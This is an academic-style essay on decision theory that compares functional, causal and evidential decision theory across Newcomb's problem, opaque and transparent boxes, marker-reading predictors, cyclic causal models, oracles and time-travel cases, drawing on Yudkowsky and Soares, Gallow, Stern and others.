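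Spohn's decision node occupies the same place in the graph as F, but it stands for an event in the agent's life, whereas F isn't an event and has no date. FDT thereby avoids the problem of C₁ and C₂. If the predictor's model and the agent's later deliberation compute the same function, supposing a different output changes both.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between F and the things that vary with it "subjunctive dependence". *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) says that two implementations of the same function have identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons", and that this remains true when we suppose that the function had a different output.

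Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate subjunctive dependence with two working calculators on opposite sides of the world that both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither display affects the other, but both depend on what the sum is. If a scribe copies the answer from a calculator in Paris, what she writes depends on the display causally, and also subjunctively, since she would have written something else if the display had been different. They therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. Correlation alone is not enough, because if the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

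People and aliens might discover arithmetic independently, and their calculators would still agree, so the matching answers don't depend on a common cause such as the shared history of calculators on Earth. Someone who knew exactly how both machines worked, but hadn't yet done the sum, should expect them to agree, and no further physical fact would stop one display from being evidence about the other. A node for the sum would account for this correlation in her beliefs, but it's less clear that the node belongs in a causal graph. The Markov condition constrains chances, and a working calculator has no chance of giving any answer but the correct one, so the correlation exists only in the beliefs of someone who doesn't know the answer.

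Salamon gives a case in which intervening on the computation and intervening on the innards give different results. An agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against Clippy. She can't affect Clippy, and Clippy can't scan her brain, but she thinks it likely that the same algorithm produces both their choices. Suppose she is certain of it, and the payoffs are those used for the identical programs. Surgery on her innards leaves Clippy's choice unaffected, so defecting is better by 1, as it was with surgery on the act. Even an agent who could redesign her whole brain would defect if she counted only the physical effects of the new design. Surgery on the algorithm's output changes both choices, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1.

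FDT also recommends smoking in the smoking-gene case, where EDT recommends abstaining. The gene may influence the agent's decision, but it doesn't compute it:

G → F → S, G → L

Surgery on F deletes the arrow from G, so her risk of cancer is 0.30 whatever she does. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent couldn't consistently take one box and smoke. FDT recommends doing both, and gives a principled reason for treating a predictor differently from a gene.

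The Death in Damascus case, which gave Levinstein and Soares their title, provides a further argument for intervening upstream of the act. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has perfectly predicted whether she will be in Damascus or Aleppo and will be waiting there. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. If she sets F, Death's location changes with hers, so she sees that she will die either way and stays in Damascus to save the $1,000. If she sets only her act, Death's location stays fixed, and at least one city always seems to offer a 50% chance of survival or better. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this agent would refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin, even though it would give her a real 50% chance of escaping. A method of evaluation that leads her to refuse the coin is hard to defend.

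### Whether the agent chooses an act or a rule

Almost everyone agrees that a one-boxing disposition is worth having if the predictor can detect it, but they disagree about what this implies for an agent already standing in front of the boxes.

Sjölander compares decision theories from the perspective of a policy-maker who can promote one throughout a population. Let Δ be the amount by which promoting CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability of a two-boxing forecast. EDT gives better results if Δ is greater than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, which is 0.001 here. In the common-cause model, where changing C changes the forecast, Δ is 0.98. If the predictor looks only at people's age, sex and education, which learning a decision theory wouldn't change, Δ is zero and CDT gives better results.

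This is a sensible way to decide what to teach people, but an individual agent isn't setting a policy. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) objects that decision theory is about which choices are rational, not which dispositions are beneficial to have. On the argument from wealth, Bentham's Bulldog agrees with Lewis that a situation can reward irrationality. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the two camps keep disagreeing because FDT is really a theory of commitment.

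Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they have changed the subject. They grant that a problem is unfair if it rewards agents for how they reach decisions, such as one where a predictor rewards people for choosing whatever comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do. They argue that she has a say in what her decision procedure recommends, even if she has none in which procedure she uses. A two-boxer can agree but still say that her influence over the recommendation comes too late to affect whether there is money in the box.

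She would do best if she had a one-boxing disposition when the predictor examined her and then took both boxes, which would get her $1,001,000. But if F is the output of everything she thinks up to the moment she acts, changing her mind at the last moment would mean that F was "two-box" all along, and a predictor with a good model of her would have foreseen it. Only something like a twitch could make her act differ from F.

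This answer demands a lot of the predictor. Neal objects that Spohn's early decision contradicts the ordinary experience of reconsidering an opinion and reaching a quite different one. FDT can accommodate this if the predictor's model reproduces the change of mind. But if the predictor only registered what sort of person she was, her later reasoning isn't part of the prediction, and the arrow from F to P is a mistake. She can't tell from the 99% record which kind of predictor she faces.

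### Surgery on a mathematical fact

We know roughly how one could intervene on a disposition. A drug or a persuasive book might do it. But F is the value of a mathematical function for a particular input. If that value is "two-box", it could not have been "one-box", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been 7337. To evaluate one-boxing, the agent then has to suppose something impossible and work out what else would have been true.

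Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be a necessary truth. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function. This doesn't help, because the predictor models the function she actually uses. For the forecast to match, she would have to imagine that the predictor expected her actual function to behave like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

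FDT therefore takes as given a graph of which things depend on F. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. According to MacDermott and colleagues, EDT needs only observations of similar agents, CDT needs a trial that assigns acts at random, and updateless CDT needs one that assigns decision rules at random. FDT would require assigning different values to a mathematical function, which nobody knows how to do. They suggest substituting updateless EDT, since it needs only observed frequencies and disagrees with FDT mainly in disputed cases like the smoking gene.

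Bentham's Bulldog argues that the problem is fatal to FDT. A realistic predictor runs a slightly different program from the agent's. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that there is no fact about what the predictor's program would have done if hers had given a different output, which is impossible, and so FDT makes no recommendation in Newcomb's problem. Using ordinary conditional probabilities instead, we could ask what the agent should expect the predictor's program to do, given that hers recommends one-boxing, but that is updateless EDT, which again treats abstaining from smoking as good news about the gene.

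It may be unclear whether two systems run the same program. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. If the sign means the same there as here, the calculator gives the negative of our calculator's answers. If it means the opposite, the calculator does the same sums as ours in a different notation. Nothing in the machine determines which description is right.

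Readers on LessWrong offered two replies to Bentham's Bulldog. One is that causal graphs have similar problems, because Pearl defines causes in terms of interventions and interventions in terms of causes. This is a fair point about definitions, but in practice we can randomise a drug and not a sum.

The other reply is better. Suppose two agents are programs written in languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. The first agent can prove that translating a program never changes what it does. If she assumes that her program cooperates, she can deduce that her twin's does too, and likewise for defecting. She doesn't need to settle whether the two are "really" the same algorithm. MacAskill's two calculators aren't a problem either, since knowing one answer tells us the other. This works well for exact translations, but no such proof is available for a predictor with a brain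 scan and a 99% record. There, the 0.99 on the arrow from F to P comes from the record of past choices.

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that CDT too makes an impossible supposition, because it changes the act while holding the decision function fixed. Schwarz denied this in a referee's report on their paper. When a causal decision theorist considers taking one box, she can suppose that her decision function recommends it, and hold fixed only what her choice doesn't affect, including the forecast. Surgery on B does give some probability to agents who act against their dispositions, but such an agent breaks a causal regularity, not a law of arithmetic. Even with a perfect predictor, a causal decision theorist only has to suppose that the forecast was wrong, which is easier to make sense of than supposing that a function has a different value.

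### A predictor who reads a marker

A commenter on Salamon's post imagines a predictor who looks only at the color of a dot on each person's forehead. A red dot always indicates a mental dysfunction that makes the person answer "one box!" to every question. A blue dot always indicates a working brain, and everyone with a working brain has so far taken both boxes. The predictor has never been wrong, but nothing in the procedure resembles the agent's reasoning. The commenter thinks every theory in the discussion would recommend two-boxing in this case, and suspects that two-boxers have this kind of predictor in mind.

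For a closer comparison, suppose that the dot is right 99% of the time about either choice, and that the agent can't see her own. Let K be the condition that produces the dot and also influences how people decide:

K → F → B, K → P

Surgery on F deletes the arrow from K to F, so the forecast has the same probability whatever F recommends, and two-boxing is better by the usual $1,000. If the predictor instead computes F, it can have the same track record, but one-boxing is then better by $979,000. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing against only some reliable predictors, whereas EDT recommends it against all of them unless the agent has further evidence about her dot.

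Neal thinks this leaves FDT with very little to contribute. The predictors we could build today would sort people into categories and forecast whatever most people in each category had done before, without modelling anyone's decision function. If FDT recommends two-boxing against these predictors, its followers end up poorer than one-boxers, and its defenders can no longer argue that it makes people richer. For FDT to recommend one-boxing, its defenders would have to say that if the agent's function had a different output, all the earlier participants whose behaviour the predictor studied would have chosen differently too. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

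A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. Neal argues that if functionalism about consciousness is right, the simulation would be conscious, and the agent couldn't tell whether she was the simulation or the real participant. Suppose she thinks these equally likely and cares about what the real participant wins. Taking one box causes the million to be there if she is the simulation, while taking both gains an extra $1,000 if she is the real participant. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it and FDT isn't needed.

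Bentham's Bulldog finds this line of thought bizarre and raises two objections. First, we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case the agent knows she isn't the simulation. Second, a self-interested simulation wouldn't care about the real participant's money anyway. One reader replies that if the agent can tell the difference, and it affects her choice, the simulation isn't a good predictor of her. This answers the first objection only if the difference does affect her choice. It doesn't answer the second, so Neal's argument needs an agent who would care about the real participant's winnings even if she were the simulation.

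Bentham's Bulldog also uses the contrast between markers and simulations to object to FDT. Suppose one predictor looks for a gene correlated with two-boxing, another runs a simulation, and both make mistakes about exactly the same people. Their predictions always match, so it seems absurd that the agent's choice should depend on which one filled the box. Yet FDT appears to recommend two-boxing against the first and one-boxing against the second. A reader replies that if the simulation always agrees with the gene, the simulated choice must depend on the gene and not on what FDT recommends, so FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases.

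That reply assumes that the agreement would continue if the function's output were different, which isn't stated in the example. A more general reply is that CDT also distinguishes between predictors in this way. Suppose the clerk who fills the box after watching the agent choose happens to misread the choice in the same cases where the gene-reader makes a mistake. The two fill the same boxes every time, but CDT recommends one-boxing in the clerk's game and two-boxing in the gene-reader's, because only the clerk would respond to a different choice. Anyone who evaluates options by intervention has to accept that two processes can agree in every actual case and still call for different decisions. The objection therefore counts against FDT only if it also counts against CDT, the theory Bentham's Bulldog considers probably correct.

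An agent may not know whether the predictor computes F or reads a marker. If she averages over the two graphs, as Stern's version of CDT does, one-boxing is better if her credence that the forecast depends on F exceeds 1/980. A follower of FDT would therefore take one box against a predictor with a 99% record unless she was nearly certain that it relied on something like the dot.

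## When the agent learns the prediction before choosing

In a well-known variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The agent can see whether the million is there before she takes anything, so the forecast can influence her choice and the graph needs an arrow from P to B. If we also draw the backward arrow from B to P, the two arrows form a loop:

B → P → B

To see what the loop implies, we can write each arrow as an equation. Let B be 1 if the agent takes only the box that may hold the million, and 0 if she takes both. Let P be 1 if the predictor forecast one-boxing, and 0 if it forecast two-boxing. If the predictor never errs, the backward arrow gives P = B. The arrow from P to B gives an equation for how the agent responds to what she sees, and she has four simple ways to respond:

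| What the agent does | Her equation | Values that fit both equations |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box whatever she sees | B = 1 | B = P = 1 |
| Takes both boxes whatever she sees | B = 0 | B = P = 0 |
| Conforms to the forecast | B = P | B = P = 1, or B = P = 0 |
| Does the opposite of the forecast | B = 1 − P | None |

The contrary agent in the bottom row takes both boxes if she sees the million and only the empty box if she doesn't. Putting P = B into her equation gives B = 1 − B, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. The conforming agent's equations have two solutions. She might find the million and take one box, or find no million and take both, and the equations don't determine which will happen or how likely each is.

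Making the predictor fallible doesn't give either agent's equations a unique solution. Suppose it errs 1% of the time, whatever the agent does. When it errs, P = 1 − B, which reverses the two agents' results, so the contrary agent's equations have two solutions and the conforming agent's have none. The contrary agent's equations therefore have no solution 99% of the time and two solutions the other 1%.

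The usual factorisation also fails. The product of Pr(B | P) and Pr(P | B), summed over all four combinations of B and P, should be 1. The sum is 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98 for the conforming agent and 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for the contrary agent.

### Surgery on a loop

Surgery on B replaces the agent's equation with a constant, which breaks the loop. With the infallible predictor, do(B = 1) gives P = 1 and do(B = 0) gives P = 0. Each intervention gives exactly one solution for each of the four agents, including the contrary agent, whose model had no solution before. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, point out that an intervention can also leave a solvable model without a solution. They therefore define a model separately from its solutions, so that interventions are always well defined.

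CDT now values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000. If the agent sees that the box is empty, the solution under do(B = 1) still has P = 1, so the calculation that favours one-boxing includes a million dollars that she can see isn't there. If she sees the million instead, the solution under do(B = 0) implies that the box is empty. When the box was opaque, nothing the agent knew could contradict the backward arrow in this way.

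Holding P at the value she has seen would avoid the contradiction, but it amounts to deleting the backward arrow, and two-boxing is then better by the usual $1,000.

Loops can be meaningful, and scientists use them to model feedback. *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini, 2025) gives a rule that assigns probabilities to any loop that has at least one solution and whose variables take finitely many values. For the transparent boxes, the rule works roughly as follows. We cut the loop at P and pick a provisional forecast at random. The agent responds to it, and the predictor responds to the agent. We then keep only the runs in which the predictor's forecast equals the provisional one.

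With an infallible predictor, the conforming agent gets each of her two solutions half the time. The contrary agent has no solutions, so the rule doesn't apply to her. With a 99% accurate predictor, the conforming agent's surviving runs are exactly those in which the predictor is right, and the contrary agent's are exactly those in which it is wrong. The predictor is therefore always right about one agent and always wrong about the other, even though we set its accuracy at 99%.

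Ferradini and colleagues prove that the ordinary factorisation holds only for models that have one solution on average. The average numbers of solutions here are 1.98 and 0.02. So the theory of cyclic models can give the loop definite probabilities, but not the ones that defined Newcomb's problem.

### Predicting the rule instead of the act

MacDermott and colleagues argue that the trouble isn't fundamentally about causation. Suppose we say only that the predictor fills the box in 99% of cases where the agent one-boxes, and leaves it empty in 99% of cases where she two-boxes. This description doesn't mention causes, but the contrary agent still makes it false. A problem is ill-defined if it requires this accuracy for every possible agent and also lets the agent see the result before choosing.

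One way out is to stipulate that contrary agents never play. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to have the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and fill the box only if she would then take it alone. The forecast then depends on her decision rule R, through the predictor's mechanism Q in their mechanised graph:

R → Q → P → B, R → B

This graph has no loop, because nothing in it influences R. We can choose any probabilities for the forecast given the rule, and any for the act given the rule and the forecast, without risk of contradiction. With a predictor who is right about the rule 99% of the time, the four agents can expect these amounts:

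| Decision rule | Expected money |
|---|---|
| Always take one box | $990,000 |
| Conform: one box if full, both if empty | $990,010 |
| Always take both boxes | $11,000 |
| Do the opposite: both if full, one if empty | $10,010 |

The contrary agent no longer creates a paradox. The predictor usually foresees that she would take both boxes if she saw the million, so it leaves the box empty, and she takes only the empty box. The forecast was still correct, because it was about what she would have done if the box had been full.

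This repair does not support an arrow from B to P. B records only what the agent does given what she actually sees, but the forecast is about what she would do if she saw a full box, which she may never see. In the original problem her rule and her act always match, so it is easy to mistake a forecast of one for a forecast of the other.

Once she can see the contents, both CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes. Her choice is no longer evidence about the forecast, since she already knows it, and two-boxing gets her $1,000 more. But MacDermott and colleagues note that followers of either theory would have wanted to commit beforehand to taking one box if it was full, which would have raised their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. Updateless theories, including functional decision theory, recommend one-boxing without a prior commitment.

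### Evidence about the effects of a choice

An agent can also have evidence about the effects of her choice without a loop, as long as the evidence doesn't influence what she chooses. Philosophers usually imagine that such evidence comes from an oracle, a crystal ball or a time traveller.

In one of Stern's examples, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking during pregnancy can cause this, and so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous for the baby. She would find smoking slightly unpleasant. Should she take it up? With G for the condition, S for smoking, W for the baby's weight and I for an intervention on smoking, the graph is

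I → S → W ← G

Suppose the condition affects 10% of babies, smoking and the condition each always make a baby underweight, and nothing else does. Before the oracle speaks, I and G are independent. W is a collider, so learning its value from the oracle makes them dependent. If she intervenes to abstain, the baby must have the condition, since nothing else could make it underweight. If she intervenes to smoke, smoking explains the low weight, and the probability of the condition is still 10%.

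Her intervention is therefore now strongly correlated with something it doesn't affect. Under Meek and Glymour's rule, she conditions on that intervention and so should now smoke, even though smoking can't remove a genetic condition.

An agent can ordinarily take account of her evidence before or after she performs surgery on her act, with the same result. Gallow proves this in *Decision and Foreknowledge* for evidence that isn't about anything downstream of the act. When the agent learns about an effect of her act, the order matters, and three proposals give different answers.

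Hitchcock extended causal graphs to crystal balls and time travellers. On Hitchcock's approach, the agent intervenes on her act first and then conditions on the oracle's news. Stern also intervenes on the act, but treats the news as though a separate intervention had brought it about. Gallow defends the order that orthodox CDT implies, in which the agent first updates on all her evidence and then asks what each act would bring about. If the woman initially thought herself equally likely to smoke or abstain, they give these probabilities that the baby has the condition:

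| | If she smokes | If she abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock | 0.10 | 1 |
| Stern | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gallow | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The figure of 0.18 is the probability of the condition given only that the baby will be underweight (0.1/0.55). Hitchcock's procedure can recommend smoking, while the other two recommend abstaining.

Another case shows why causal decision theorists will probably find Hitchcock's answer hard to accept. A burglar will roll a die to choose one of 1,000 houses, then break down its door. Your crystal ball shows your own door lying on the ground tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, which would hurt your foot. Under Hitchcock's procedure, you should kick it down, because that lowers the probability that your house is burgled from nearly 1 to 1 in 1,000. But kicking down your door has no influence on which house the burglar chooses.

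On Stern's procedure, you evaluate both options as if the door will fall for reasons unconnected with you or the burglar. The probability of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 either way, so you should spare your foot. But the crystal ball showed only that the door will be down, not why, and Stern accepts that you shouldn't actually believe it will fall for unconnected reasons. The defence adds to Stern's account of genuine choice the condition that your choice must also be independent of everything you already have evidence about. You therefore choose using probabilities that don't come from conditioning on your evidence, which Stern admits may count against CDT.

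The procedure makes more sense when the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's choice. Stern imagines a patient whose statistical model includes only the future state of her lungs. A medical test has just shown her that they are already black and will stay that way. Nothing she does now will affect this, so it is right to treat the blackening as fixed from outside. This reasoning doesn't apply when an oracle reports what will happen as a result of her choice.

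Gallow illustrates this with a choice between $1 and $100. An oracle announces that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. Under Stern's procedure, you hold that fixed while evaluating both options. You will then be $100 richer even if you take the $1, so the procedure permits you to take it. This seems plainly wrong, because you can know that something will happen without knowing that it will happen whatever you do.

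They also disagree about a smoker who learns that her lungs will blacken, in a world where smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs. Stern thinks she should smoke, since the damage will happen anyway. Gallow adds that almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs. He replies that if she smokes, her choice will probably cause her death.

Gallow's own view also has a drawback. An oracle tells a soldier that he will survive tomorrow's battle. The soldier can spend his savings on armour that raises his chance of survival from 10% to 90%, and he values his life ten times as much as his savings. Let x be his credence that he will buy the armour. If he buys it, it probably saves his life, but if he doesn't, he survives anyway and the armour would have been a waste. On Gallow's version of CDT, buying is worth 9 + x and not buying is worth 11 − 9x. He should buy if x is above 0.2 and keep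 his money if it is below, so the advice depends on what he already expects to do. Gallow considers this a real problem for CDT but not a new one, because it also arises with predictors who know nothing of the future.

### Time travellers

Nikk Effingham claims that in time travel cases, a causal decision theorist should do what EDT recommends, and for causal reasons. Bourne and Caddick Bourne set out and criticise his argument in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (2024).

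A healthy, determined man plans to travel to 1930 and kill his own grandfather, and someone offers you a bet at ten million to one that he will succeed. You should refuse, because his success would be a contradiction. He will fail, even if that takes a freak accident. The University of Birmingham's *Time Travel*, an announcement of Effingham's book, suggests that he might have a heart attack, miss, or shoot the wrong person.

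Effingham infers that when we ask what would happen if someone acted, we should prefer any possible outcome, however unlikely, to an impossible one. Suppose you can trick an enemy into attempting an impossible journey through time, and only a very rare virus could stop the attempt. By this rule, the virus would strike if you played the trick. Whether it strikes therefore depends on your choice, even though you do nothing to spread it. Effingham thinks this is either causal dependence or a good enough substitute for it in such cases.

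The argument is less convincing when other outcomes are possible. In Daniel Nolan's example, a time traveller at an archaeological dig reads in a newspaper from the future that a person with one thumb will find a valuable statue. Everyone there seems to have two thumbs, and she has a pair of hedge clippers. Effingham advises her to cut off a thumb. Bourne and Caddick Bourne object that even if she did, some other person with one thumb might still find the statue, which involves no contradiction. To rule this out, we have to hold fixed that everyone else has two thumbs. Together with the newspaper report, that already implies that she finds the statue and loses a thumb, so she can start digging without first cutting one off.

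Effingham's starting point does help with loops. Suppose the predictor works from an accurate record of the future, and a contrary agent facing the transparent boxes tries to do the opposite of the forecast. The equations for this case have no solution, so she can't succeed. Something will stop her, perhaps a slip of the hand. If we add a small chance of such an accident to the model, the only solutions are those in which it occurs. The rule of Ferradini and colleagues then gives the accident a probability of 1, however small its initial chance. Someone who believes in a literal, infallible backward link must therefore believe that ordinary people who try to defy the forecast will always have an accident.

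Bourne and Caddick Bourne use such accidents to defend two-boxing when the box is opaque and the predictor has a record of the future. An agent who decides to take both boxes might fumble, end up with only one, and find $1,000,000 in it. They think a causal decision theorist could reasonably choose either way. This seems too favorable to two-boxing. If f is the chance of an accident, deciding to take both boxes is worth $1,000,000f + $1,000(1 − f). Unless an accident is certain, that is less than the $1,000,000 from deciding to take one. The choice here affects what is in the box, and CDT gives no reason to ignore that effect.

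### Seeing a prediction that the choice causes

If the choice causes the prediction, an agent who sees the contents of the box has evidence about an effect of her choice, as does the woman who hears from the oracle. The agent can then use the same three procedures.

Take the backward-arrow graph with the 99% predictor. Suppose the agent initially thinks herself equally likely to take one box or both, and that what she sees doesn't influence her choice, so there is no loop. While the box is opaque, all three procedures give the usual $990,000 and $11,000. Once she can see inside, they no longer agree:

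| | Sees the million: one box, both boxes | Sees an empty box: one box, both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock | $1,000,000, $1,001,000 | $0, $1,000 |
| Stern | $1,000,000, $1,001,000 | $0, $1,000 |
| Gallow | $999,900, $20,900 | $980,100, $1,100 |

Hitchcock's and Stern's procedures both end with the forecast at the value she has seen, so two-boxing wins by $1,000 in spite of the backward arrow. (With an infallible predictor, Hitchcock's gives no value at all to an act that contradicts the forecast, since it would have to condition on something with probability zero.)

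On Gallow's procedure, the agent uses what she sees to work out what she will probably do, and then asks what would be different if she did something else. When she sees an empty box, she is 99% confident that she will take both. If she took one instead, the backward arrow implies that the box would very probably have been full. One-boxing is therefore worth 0.99 × $990,000 = $980,100, even though she can see that the box is empty.

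Treating the agent's choice as an intervention doesn't determine which procedure she should use. Gallow thinks such cases refute Meek and Glymour's claim that CDT and EDT differ only about whether choices are interventions. Anyone who wants the backward arrow to justify one-boxing when the agent can see the million has to adopt something like Gallow's procedure, under which an agent who sees that the box is empty should also take only that box and leave the $1,000.
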